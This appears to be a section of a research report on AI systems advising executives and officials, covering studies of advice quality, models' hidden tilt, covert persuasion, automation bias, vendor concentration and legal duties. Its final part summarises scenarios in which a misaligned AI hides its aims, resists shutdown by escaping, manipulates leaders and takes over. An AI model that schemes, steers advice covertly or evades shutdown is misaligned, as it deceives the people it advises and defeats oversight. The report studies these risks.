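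AI advice did better in a larger experiment on business plans. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, 976 managers each wrote a plan for a start-up that would halve restaurant food waste within five years. Each then revised it alone, with the general-purpose model GPT-4o, or with a specialized system of three AI assistants running on the same model. Two experts rated every plan on a five-point scale without knowing how its author had produced it.

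Using GPT-4o rather than working alone raised the experts' ratings by about a quarter of a point and their estimates of the plan's chance of success by 6 percentage points. The managers' own estimates of their chances rose by less than 2 points, so on average their extra optimism was justified. With the specialized system, the managers' estimates rose by about 3 points, but the experts saw no overall improvement.

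The specialized system improved the plans of the 184 managers with at least ten years' experience by 0.42 points. Among the 113 participants with doctorates, it raised estimates of success by 8 points without clearly improving their plans, and most of them asked it only one question. These groups are small, so the differences may not hold up in another study. A single session with either AI system also raised participants' scores for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgment.

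The participants were online recruits with an average of four years of managerial experience, and they had no company at stake. Even so, the results of the two experiments are compatible. A language model can often point out a missing cost or customer, which can improve a plan. A share price's movement over a month is close to unpredictable, so a confident answer can make people surer of a forecast but does little to make it more accurate.

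Other studies also find that AI can perform business tasks well, but that its performance depends on the conditions. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, found that resolving ambiguities in a business problem improved the resulting decisions, especially by keeping them within the stated constraints. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) reports that GPT-4o outperformed human players on profit and market share in a simulated car market but handled unpredictable events badly. However, the human players were students and bank managers, and the model made the decisions itself instead of advising anyone.

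### What the law asks of directors

Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts set the standard for much of American business. They rarely second-guess directors who informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest. Section 141(e) of the state's corporation law also protects directors who rely in good faith on company records or on reports from officers, employees and board committees. *AI In The C-Suite* (2026) explains that this protection extends to reliance on any other "person" if the company chose that person with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the person's expertise. Directors often rely on accountants, lawyers and investment banks under this provision.

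A chatbot does not fit easily into this list. Mondaq argues that AI is not a "person" who can exercise professional judgment or take legal responsibility, so directors must rely on the people who use and check its output, not on the output itself. JD Supra points out that California's law raises a similar problem because it too covers only reports from specified persons.

A director who asks ChatGPT at home about a merger may have no legal protection for relying on the answer. If the finance chief puts the same answer in a report to the board, the director is probably protected, unless there was reason to doubt it. The director may not know that a chatbot wrote the answer. US commanders were in the same position with the report about the Chinese ship.

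Directors still cannot accept advice blindly. They also have a duty to oversee the company, which Delaware lawyers call the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 case. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) argues that a board using AI to monitor the company must make a good-faith effort to test and supervise the system, but need not understand how it works internally. This is informed opinion rather than settled law. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had decided a *Caremark* claim about AI risks by May 2026. The Krafton judgment did not settle the question because it concerned a broken contract.

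Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue that courts defer to directors because they assume directors have exercised judgment, and that this assumption weakens when directors neither understand nor seriously question the AI system behind a decision. Directors have often relied on bankers' valuations that they could not have produced themselves, but they could question the banker, who had a professional reputation to protect and might have to defend the valuation in court.

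### How executives differ from heads of government

A chief executive usually needs fewer people's consent than a president or prime minister does. Major deals may require a vote by the board or shareholders, but executives can often fire managers or change a product's release date on their own authority. Kim's plan, which began with a chatbot's answer, led to three dismissals in about a month, and a court took more than eight months to reverse one of them. But a board can usually dismiss a chief executive at any time, unless that person also controls the shares.

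Executives also disclose less than public officials, because freedom of information laws like the one that exposed Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history generally don't cover private companies. Executives' conversations with AI systems are most likely to emerge in a lawsuit. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* warns that these conversations may not count as confidential legal advice and could become evidence. That risk may make executives more careful, or it may encourage them to delete the record. Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted some relevant ChatGPT logs.

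Profit and loss provide a check on bad advice that governments lack. A company that keeps following bad advice loses money, and competitors with better advice can take its customers. This check works best for frequent decisions with quick results, such as setting prices. An acquisition may take years to succeed or fail, for reasons that have little to do with the original advice, and flattered chief executives tend to stick with a failing strategy. Losses are also unlikely to expose a small bias. If an AI advisor steered a company toward its developer's cloud services at a price 2% too high, the company would probably see only a slightly larger bill.

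## Do AI systems tilt their advice, and does the tilt change decisions?

AI systems do tilt their advice, though they differ in how far and in which direction. In experiments, slanted assistants have changed people's opinions and choices, with effects ranging from large to barely detectable. Researchers have tested how soldiers and officer cadets respond to AI advice, but have done very little such testing with policymakers.

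### Finding out which side a model is on

Many questions that leaders ask have no correct answer, so counting mistakes cannot reveal a tilt. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, therefore first established which side each model favored. They put together 220 contested questions on public policy, moral dilemmas, etiquette, software and trust in AI, each with two opposing answers. They forced each of six models to pick an answer six times per question and treated its usual choice as its own side.

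They then raised the same questions in fresh conversations. Some users asked for the strongest argument for a particular side. Others mentioned a leaning and asked for help thinking the question through, either as a hypothetical or as a decision they faced themselves. Each version had users on both sides. Two other AI models scored the replies from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that favored the side the tested model had picked.

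Suppose a model's replies tilt toward canceling student debt, and positive scores mean a reply favors canceling. Its reply scores +3 when the user leans toward canceling and +1 when the user leans against it. The average, 2, measures the model's own tilt, and half the difference, 1, measures the influence of the user's leaning. A model that only echoed its users would score +4 and −4, which gives 0 for its own tilt and 4 for the user's influence.

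When users asked for an argument, all six models came close to that last result, averaging 3.87 for the user's request and almost nothing for their own side. When users wanted help with a decision, the models' own preferences began to influence their answers. For example, Qwen3.8-27B preferred REST to GraphQL, two common ways for programs to exchange data. It wrote a flawless case for GraphQL on request, but when a user who leaned toward GraphQL wanted help deciding, it argued for REST.

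On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen and Ministral 14B mostly followed the user's leaning, while Grok 4.6 moved toward its own. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B gave no verdict in about 88% of their replies, but their neutrality had different causes. When forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions, and Sonnet on only 4%. An energy minister who favored a gas plant would probably get her own opinion back from the first three models, Grok's opinion from Grok, and no recommendation from the other two.

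The models also criticized users more often when the users disagreed with the model's side. In the hypothetical version, replies were one-sidedly critical of the user's position 46% of the time when the user disagreed with the model's side and 16% of the time when the user agreed. In 85% of the critical replies, the model did not present any view as its own. Sonnet presented a view as its own in 42% of its critical replies, Grok in 1% and Muse in none.

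Pradhan and colleagues call this covert steering, which is too strong a term for some of it. Grok gave a verdict in nearly every reply, so its users could see that it was taking a side, but they could not see that another model might have given the opposite verdict.

### What the open models revealed

A model can favor a side without showing it in its advice. Three of the six models are open, so Pradhan and colleagues could examine the numbers inside them as they processed each question. They trained a probe, a simple statistical test, to identify from those numbers which side the model favored. Ministral's advice followed users' political leanings almost perfectly, yet the probe identified the side Ministral itself favored with 88% accuracy, compared with 53% for a baseline guess.

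The researchers next altered the internal numbers to push each model away from its own side. Qwen's average score in the hypothetical version went from +1.29 to −1.76, and Ministral's advice also reversed, but Muse's barely moved. A random push of the same strength had no such effect. When users had asked for an argument, the push changed almost nothing. This is good evidence that the internal signal causes the tilt in Qwen and Ministral, and only when they give advice. With the tilt removed, however, the models followed the user instead, which is close to sycophancy.

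The study has important limits. AI models did all the scoring, each version used a single English template, and the models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Officials might see more or less tilt in normal use.

The results do not establish that any model plans to influence people. A model's "side" here is only the answer it gives when it has to choose, and a system trained on human writing will probably have some leanings. The tilt also appeared on questions about etiquette and software, where it is hard to see what a model would gain. A system seeking power would have most reason to tilt its advice on the 20 questions about trusting AI, but all six models tilted their advice most on moral dilemmas. That is weak evidence against a hidden aim, since a careful system might hold back on those 20 questions. The results would also look the same if a developer had deliberately trained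 in a tilt.

### Advice on war and diplomacy

Foreign policy advice also varies between models. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested models using 400 expert-written scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The researchers varied the countries involved to produce 66,473 questions. In one scenario, a country that has declared a border treaty void must either accept the existing border or rush troops into the disputed area.

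Of the seven models in the study, Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All seven also varied their advice by country, often recommending less forceful action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* reports a similar pattern in eight models, with France among the countries that received more forceful advice.

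If an American official and a Chinese official described the same crisis to the same model, the American might get more warlike advice. The cause is unclear, but the models may have learned from their training text which governments use force abroad most often, and recommend force to them more often as a result.

Jensen and colleagues stress that their scenarios have no correct answers, and they did not put the same questions to human experts. The benchmark can therefore show that one model is more hawkish than another, but not that either is too hawkish. The results are also dated, since they tested the commercial models in December 2024. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* nevertheless uses the benchmark to argue that the American and Chinese leaders should discuss common tests for AI models in crises. Testing is a sound idea, but any claim about current models needs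 new results.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played both sides in simulated nuclear crises. The paper compares Claude's handling of escalation to sophisticated human behavior, finds wishful thinking in GPT, and describes Gemini's conduct as Machiavellian. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) found that older models escalated unpredictably, and that design choices, including the wording of instructions, could significantly change the outcome. These simulations are weaker evidence about advice than the benchmark is, because playing a president is a different job from advising one.

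Advice can also be poor without being tilted. In August 2026 the Institute for Integrated Transitions, which works on conflict resolution, retested six AI systems on three real conflicts. All six still scored below the pass mark of 50 points, according to the institute's *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026).

### Assistants built to be biased

Researchers usually test whether tilted advice changes minds by building an assistant with a strong tilt. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested sentences favoring one side, and these suggestions shifted both what they wrote and the opinions they reported afterward.

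In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral AI assistant without telling them which. The biased assistants influenced opinions and decisions regardless of what participants had believed beforehand. Participants who recognized the bias were influenced just as much, although those who said they knew more about AI were slightly less affected.

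That finding is discouraging for leaders who expect staying alert to protect them, but other research suggests that people are harder to persuade when they think a model is politically biased. It is still unclear whether alertness helps. The ordinary tilt of a commercial model may also have much less effect than these deliberate tilts. Pradhan and colleagues cite research in which the effect of normal conversation, with no instruction to persuade, could be too small to detect.

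### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report the largest test of covert persuasion in everyday use. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups.

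For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It did so only when the subject fitted naturally, for instance in a conversation about jobs. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

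The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, those effects correspond to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero.

The covert chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw the subject, even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. Rarity only partly explains the small effect. Among users who saw the covert arguments because of the experiment, the estimated effect was still only about 0.07 standard deviations. The covert mentions were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. Many were also weeks old by the final survey, whereas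 participants in the open conversation gave their opinions immediately afterward.

Users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to say that it seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued harder would risk losing customers. However, Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, and told it to be restrained. A company could also train a model to be more persuasive.

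A smaller test in the same study may be more relevant to officials. During the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, and instructed it to give some people a positive view and others a balanced one. The positive version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. That is about five times the effect of the covert arguments about basic income, although the topics and survey questions differed. A one-sided assistant seems to have much more influence when its user has to discuss the subject.

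### Do soldiers trust the machine too much?

Experiments on automation bias (excessive trust in a machine's output) come closer to actual decisions. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They could then change their answer, usually after receiving advice from an AI system or a human analyst. The advice was sometimes wrong.

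*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 of the original civilian participants of similar age and education on the same task. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer for themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and trust in AI. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so military training may not explain the whole gap.

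The study also reports that cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in roughly 45% of trials. This figure is hard to interpret because it appears to count everyone who kept their first answer after correct advice, even if that answer was already correct.

More important for capture, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the source, whether human or AI, had been extensively tested. This is sensible, but it means that a good reputation gives a source more influence over individual decisions. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people make more automation bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. People may therefore be less likely to catch an excellent AI advisor's rare errors.

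Israeli military personnel were more suspicious of AI. The abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments in which 2,015 of them used a replica of an AI targeting system. Shereshevsky (2026) writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that he and his coauthors found no automation bias. Participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than from the AI, especially if many civilians might die. This reluctance, called algorithm aversion, disappeared when participants saw more detailed information. A language model can easily supply such detail, whether its recommendation is good or bad.

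A smaller Australian experiment found that AI advice had no detectable effect. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 officer cadets watch video clips and decide whether to shoot an approaching person. Some clips had labels, apparently from an AI system, that identified objects correctly or incorrectly. The cadets seemed to trust their own eyes over the labels. Unlike them, a minister who reads a two-page summary of a 400-page file does not see the evidence directly.

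In all these experiments, people also knew when they were looking at AI advice. Distrust of AI protects a decision-maker only if someone discloses that AI was involved, and no one had told the US commanders who nearly boarded a Chinese ship.

### Would ministers respond like voters?

No published experiment appears to have given ministers or legislators deliberately slanted AI advice and then measured their decisions. An experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants found no automation bias, but they had just lived through a scandal over an algorithm used to police childcare benefits. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked senior officers at two US war colleges about AI in strategic decisions. They trusted it more when it was precise, had non-lethal uses and remained under some human control. He measured their stated trust, not whether they followed any advice.

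*Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use*, a registered trial in Sri Lanka, gives government officials an AI tool for searching policy documents and reports. The trial is designed to help them use evidence, not to test a slanted advisor. A direct test would be feasible, since researchers recruited 232 elected local officials in the United States for an online experiment by emailing them, according to Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases*.

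Until someone runs such a test, the results from voters are the best available guide, but they need adjusting for officials. In the eight-week experiment, covert persuasion was limited mainly because people rarely discussed the subject. This mostly doesn't apply to officials, because an energy minister, for example, will ask about gas plants as part of her job. The 1-point result is therefore less reassuring about ministers than about voters. Slanted wording can also sway politicians, as their answers to the puzzle about 600 deaths showed.

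The 21-point result probably overstates the danger to a minister. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it, and measured the effect within minutes. A minister usually has a party line and human advisors, and will have to defend her decision to opponents who have heard other arguments.

Knowledge may help too. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) presents a model in which AI gives better-informed people more informative and less politically tilted advice. In the model, the tilt does most harm when a person's political preferences and beliefs about the facts point in different directions, as they would for a minister whose party wants the gas plant but who suspects that the power line is the better investment. This is theory, but it fits how Velez and colleagues chose their topic. A slanted AI advisor would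 probably have most influence over a minister who is new to a subject and has not yet taken a public position on it.

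## What is lost when many officials rely on the same few AI companies?

Governments that take advice from the same few AI companies lose independent opinions they could compare to catch errors, and may gradually lose the staff who could check the advice. Each company can also change its advice to all its users on the same day. Competition between the companies limits these dangers but does not remove them, partly because rival models make many of the same mistakes.

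### Who supplies governments

In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole US government, then arranged cheap access for civilian agencies. Min reports that OpenAI charged $1 to give the entire federal workforce ChatGPT for a year, and that Google and xAI charged less than 50 cents per agency. At these prices, an agency has little reason to compare products before it starts using one.

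The Pentagon opened its own AI platform, GenAI.mil, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. The platform grew from 80,000 users at launch to 1.5 million the following June (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on August 31, and the Pentagon intends the platform for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). By September, it had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

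Many of these people may only be filling out travel forms, but Pentagon officials also use the platform to write reports to Congress, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026). If a legislator's staff summarize such a report with a model from the same company, that company's product will have shaped both what the Pentagon wrote and what the legislator read.

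Britain signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in 2025. Its civil servants have built their own AI tools, called Humphrey, but these run on models from the same three companies. The European Commission built its own chatbot for staff, and France's defense ministry chose a domestic supplier, Mistral. Product names can hide further overlap, since the Copilot that British civil servants tried ran on OpenAI's models.

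### Ten advisors worth two

Suppose the energy minister asks ten advisors what the power line will cost, and each advisor's estimate has an average squared error of, say, 100. If their errors are independent, averaging the ten estimates cuts that figure to 10.

Now suppose half of each advisor's squared error comes from something they share, such as the same outdated price of steel. Averaging reduces the other half from 50 to 5, but the shared half stays at 50, for a total of 55. The average of the ten advisors is therefore only as accurate as that of 100/55, or about 1.8, independent ones. In general, the average of n equally accurate advisors whose errors have a pairwise correlation of r is as accurate as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent advisors.

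| Correlation | 3 advisors | 10 advisors | 100 advisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Three independent advisors are therefore more useful than a hundred whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. Ten separate departments that all consult one model are probably near the bottom row.

Governments have benefited from more independent advice in the past. The US Department of Energy objected to the assessment of Iraq's aluminum tubes because its experts knew things that other agencies did not, although its objection did not prevail. Such an objection is less likely if every agency drafts its assessment with the same model.

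### How often do different models make the same mistake?

Using several companies' models helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. These rates show that the errors are far from independent, though they are not the r in the formula.

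Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This suggests that the models a government would most want to consult are also the least independent of one another. A model used to grade others also tends to mark their wrong answers as correct if it makes the same mistakes, so an official who asks one chatbot to check another should expect it to miss some errors.

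*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for 15 current models tested without internet access. When models failed a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority's answer was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90%. A Colombian official would have done better to ask that model alone than to poll all 15, but would have needed to know which model it was.

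Such tests may overstate the problem. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that 37 models all got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models gave the same wrong answer, but such agreement sometimes meant the test itself was flawed. Faulty questions probably account for a larger share of the "errors" of very accurate models, because those models make few real errors.

Models may also share factual mistakes while differing in their advice, as they did on public policy in the experiments by Pradhan and colleagues. An official who consulted several models would at least learn that a question was contested.

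### Monoculture

Computer scientists call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers "algorithmic monoculture", and have studied it mainly in hiring. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that companies can end up with worse employees overall if they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each company's own method. If two companies use the same ranking, a candidate it wrongly places last at one company will also be last at the other.

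Kim and colleagues simulated 20 companies that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When the companies ranked applicants at random, almost everyone got at least one interview. When each company used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got none. Some of them may have been unqualified applicants whom careful human recruiters would also have rejected. Other theoretical work finds that monoculture can help applicants on average, because those whom every company wants can choose where to work.

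Like the rejected applicant, a policy option that the models tend to rank low will drop off the shortlist in every ministry that consults them. In the March 2026 working draft *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues expect AI to narrow the range of ways people describe problems. They accept that companies have good reason to build models with more varied ideas for scientific research, but argue that this incentive is weak in government offices, where people often prefer safe and consistent language.

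AI advisors should be compared with human advisors, who also make the same mistakes as one another. Senior officials often attended the same universities and read the same newspapers, and several countries' intelligence services were all wrong about Iraq's weapons. On creative tasks, however, one study that Kim and colleagues cite found that different models gave much more similar answers than different people did.

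### When a supplier changes its model

A supplier can alter its model's advice to everyone at once, either by retraining the model or by changing the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. xAI's chatbot, Grok, provided examples in 2025. In February, users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee for making the change without approval. In May, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed another unauthorized change.

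In July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler after xAI had instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI apologized and said the faulty instructions had been active for 16 hours. It announced its Pentagon agreement a few days later.

Users noticed all three changes quickly because the results were so strange. They would be much less likely to notice an instruction that made Grok slightly more favorable to one defense contractor. A harmful change can also be an accident. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it had made the chatbot too flattering.

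A government can prevent overnight changes to a model by running a fixed copy on its own systems. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), once the Pentagon had deployed Claude, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or see what officials typed. The Pentagon could update Claude only by replacing it with a newly trained model, which it tested first.

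This gives the government time to look for problems, but its tests may miss a secret loyalty. A government that refuses new versions will also fall behind. In a later case, an appeals court remarked that the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber".

### When a government punishes its supplier

Those two rulings came from a dispute over who decides how the military may use AI. Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses, and the company refused. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems.

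Officials lost their AI advisor within days, for reasons unrelated to the quality of its advice. The General Services Administration immediately suspended all of Anthropic's models on the platform it runs for other agencies, and the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off access the following week. Anthropic had earlier agreed to supply Congress and the courts as well as the executive branch.

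In August a federal judge in California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. The judge noted that the government's lawyers had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government planned to appeal (Stanciuc, 2026, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion of the company under a broader law (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). In October Anthropic asked that court to reconsider.

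Thayer (2026), who supports the government, makes a serious argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the August decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty an armed force faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. A general planning an operation needs to know that the software will work. But the California court found that Anthropic's limits existed only on paper, because the company had no technical means of enforcing them.

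The appeals court's majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that its motives did not matter under the broader law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the dissenting judge warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

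That pressure could affect advice as well as contracts. A supplier that fears losing the government's business has a reason to soften answers like the military chatbot's assessment of the boat strike, although there is no evidence that any company has done so. If one did, officials would get advice slanted in favor of their own superiors.

Suppliers can also cut off services to governments. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for an Israeli military unit after The Guardian reported that the unit had stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud.

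### Losing the people who can check

A ministry can replace a supplier more easily than it can replace experts who have left. Governments have some experience of this from using management consultants. In 2020 a British minister, Theodore Agnew, complained that relying on them "infantilises" the civil service by depriving able officials of the hardest work.

The best statistical evidence comes from English hospitals. In 2019 Ian Kirkpatrick, Andrew Sturdy and colleagues reported that hospital trusts spending more on consultants tended to become less efficient. They later found that hiring consultants led trusts to hire more consultants. Struggling hospitals may be more likely to hire consultants, so the consultants may not have caused all of the inefficiency. But the repeated hiring is what one would expect if outside advice replaced in-house skills instead of building them.

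Consultants also have other clients. In Australia, a PwC partner advising the government on new tax rules for multinational companies shared the confidential plans with colleagues, and the firm used them to win business from companies the rules would affect.

There is some direct evidence that AI can weaken skills. A 2025 study in Poland looked at experienced doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found growths in 28% of patients before they began using it and 22% afterwards. The skill seems to have faded within months, but the researchers compared two periods instead of assigning the AI at random, so something else may have changed. Spotting growths is also unlike judging a policy.

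Losing expertise makes capture easier because officials need it to notice a slanted summary. An engineer in the energy ministry would have asked why the memo about worn turbines came last. If the ministry stops hiring engineers because the AI system can read turbine reports, nobody will ask. The ministry could instead use AI to train its junior staff, but it would have to pay them for time spent on work that AI can do faster.

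### The case for relying on a few companies

Many officials have never had independent experts to lose. A mayor or a junior legislator may have two or three assistants and no economist. An AI advisor gives them an additional opinion, and its errors matter less than the errors they would have made without it. But models may know least about the places where officials have the least advice. In the Colombian study, no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness when it had to write its own answers, and only about half of the laws the models cited were the right ones. Giving models access to legal databases would probably help.

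The AI companies also compete with one another. The Pentagon now offers three companies' models on one platform, and it told Vincent that it wants to avoid depending on any single vendor. Federal agencies dropped Claude within days because they had alternatives, which suggests that no one company could yet force the US government to accept its terms.

Concentration also makes errors easier to find and fix. Researchers can test four widely used models much more thoroughly than 400 obscure ones, and a supplier can correct an error for all its users at once, which no one can do for a misconception shared by human officials.

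### Would state-built models help?

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer some of the benefits of a state-built model at a much lower cost. A government can keep a version for as long as it likes, examine its internal workings and adjust its behavior. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues see such models as a counterweight to the big suppliers, with three limits: the chips still come from very few companies, agencies tend to buy whatever has the best support, and someone must still decide whose values the model should have.

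Some states have gone further by funding their own models. In September 2025 Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, a model whose code and training data outsiders can inspect. This makes it harder to hide a loyalty in the model, but Apertus was less capable than the leading commercial models. Full independence is also hard to achieve. Several models from Singapore's publicly funded SEA-LION project start from ones that Google, Meta or Alibaba had already trained.

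A state-built model would protect a government from a supplier that changes its product, withdraws it or secretly favors someone. It would do less to prevent errors that models share, because its builders would probably train it on much of the same public text. It would also give whoever runs the government control over what every official's advisor recommends. A president who wanted agreeable advice throughout the civil service could order it from a state laboratory more easily than from four competing companies. A state-built model is therefore safer as one advisor among several, supervised by a body the president does not control. The engineers who maintain it would also give the government some of the expertise it needs to judge commercial models.

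## Would a misaligned AI gain more from a few leaders than from the public?

A misaligned AI would probably gain more from influencing a few leaders than the public if those leaders faced few constraints, or if the AI only needed to stop them from acting. If several independent people had to approve a decision, the AI's chances of success would fall quickly, unless they all took advice from the same system. The evidence is indirect and comes from fictional scenarios, research on how much national leaders matter, and experiments in persuading ordinary people.

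### Two votes on a committee

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds Agent-4, an AI that is better at AI research than any human. In autumn 2027, safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, and a whistleblower leaks their memo. A committee of executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

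AI 2027 has two endings, and which one happens depends on two committee members' votes. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and by 2030 AI has killed almost everyone. In the other, it votes 6–4 to slow down, and humanity survives.

Agent-4 does not persuade anyone before either vote. The main argument for continuing is fear of losing to China, while public anger and the members' own fears lead them to slow down. The votes illustrate how much can depend on two people, though nobody has captured them yet.

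Capture comes later, in the ending where Agent-4 keeps running and designs a successor, Agent-5, to protect its own interests. By December 2027, cabinet members, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can talk to Agent-5, and most do for hours every day. Within months it is a trusted advisor to most senior officials. It plays down arguments for actions that would hurt it, and it trades favors by telling one official what a senator might want in return for support. Officials who refuse to use it lose out to rivals who do.

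Kokotajlo and colleagues maintain that AI 2027 would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Agent-5 has advantages over typical lobbyists, who have not taken over any governments. It advises both sides of many political bargains and knows almost everything important that happens in the government. But advice alone does not give it control of the world. It persuades officials to let it build factories, robots and weapons, and its successor uses that power against them.

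An honest system could hold a similar position, and a leader it advises can still make a dangerous choice without being captured. In the other ending, the president asks an AI system called Safer-3 about geopolitics, and it sets out three strategies for dealing with China. He also consults his human advisors and the committee, then chooses the most aggressive strategy, which risks a nuclear war.

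### A disloyal aide, a dozen governments and an ambitious chief executive

The LessWrong essay about persuasive AI describes a much smaller plot, in which an AI system turns a politician against a longtime aide. A commenter asked what an AI could convince people of that would be catastrophic. The author had no single answer, but replied that many decisions, such as firing a particular advisor, could be catastrophic together even if none was alone. Losing the aide matters because the aide might have questioned the system's next recommendation.

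The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes the premise of *AI 2027* by giving OpenBrain two strong American competitors. In this version, the US president orders Agent-4 shut down, but copies escape. Agent-4 then contacts political leaders in several dozen countries. It claims the United States shut it down for refusing to be a tool of American dominance, and offers to help some of them with their personal ambitions. Meanwhile, tens of thousands of online bots spread the same story to the public.

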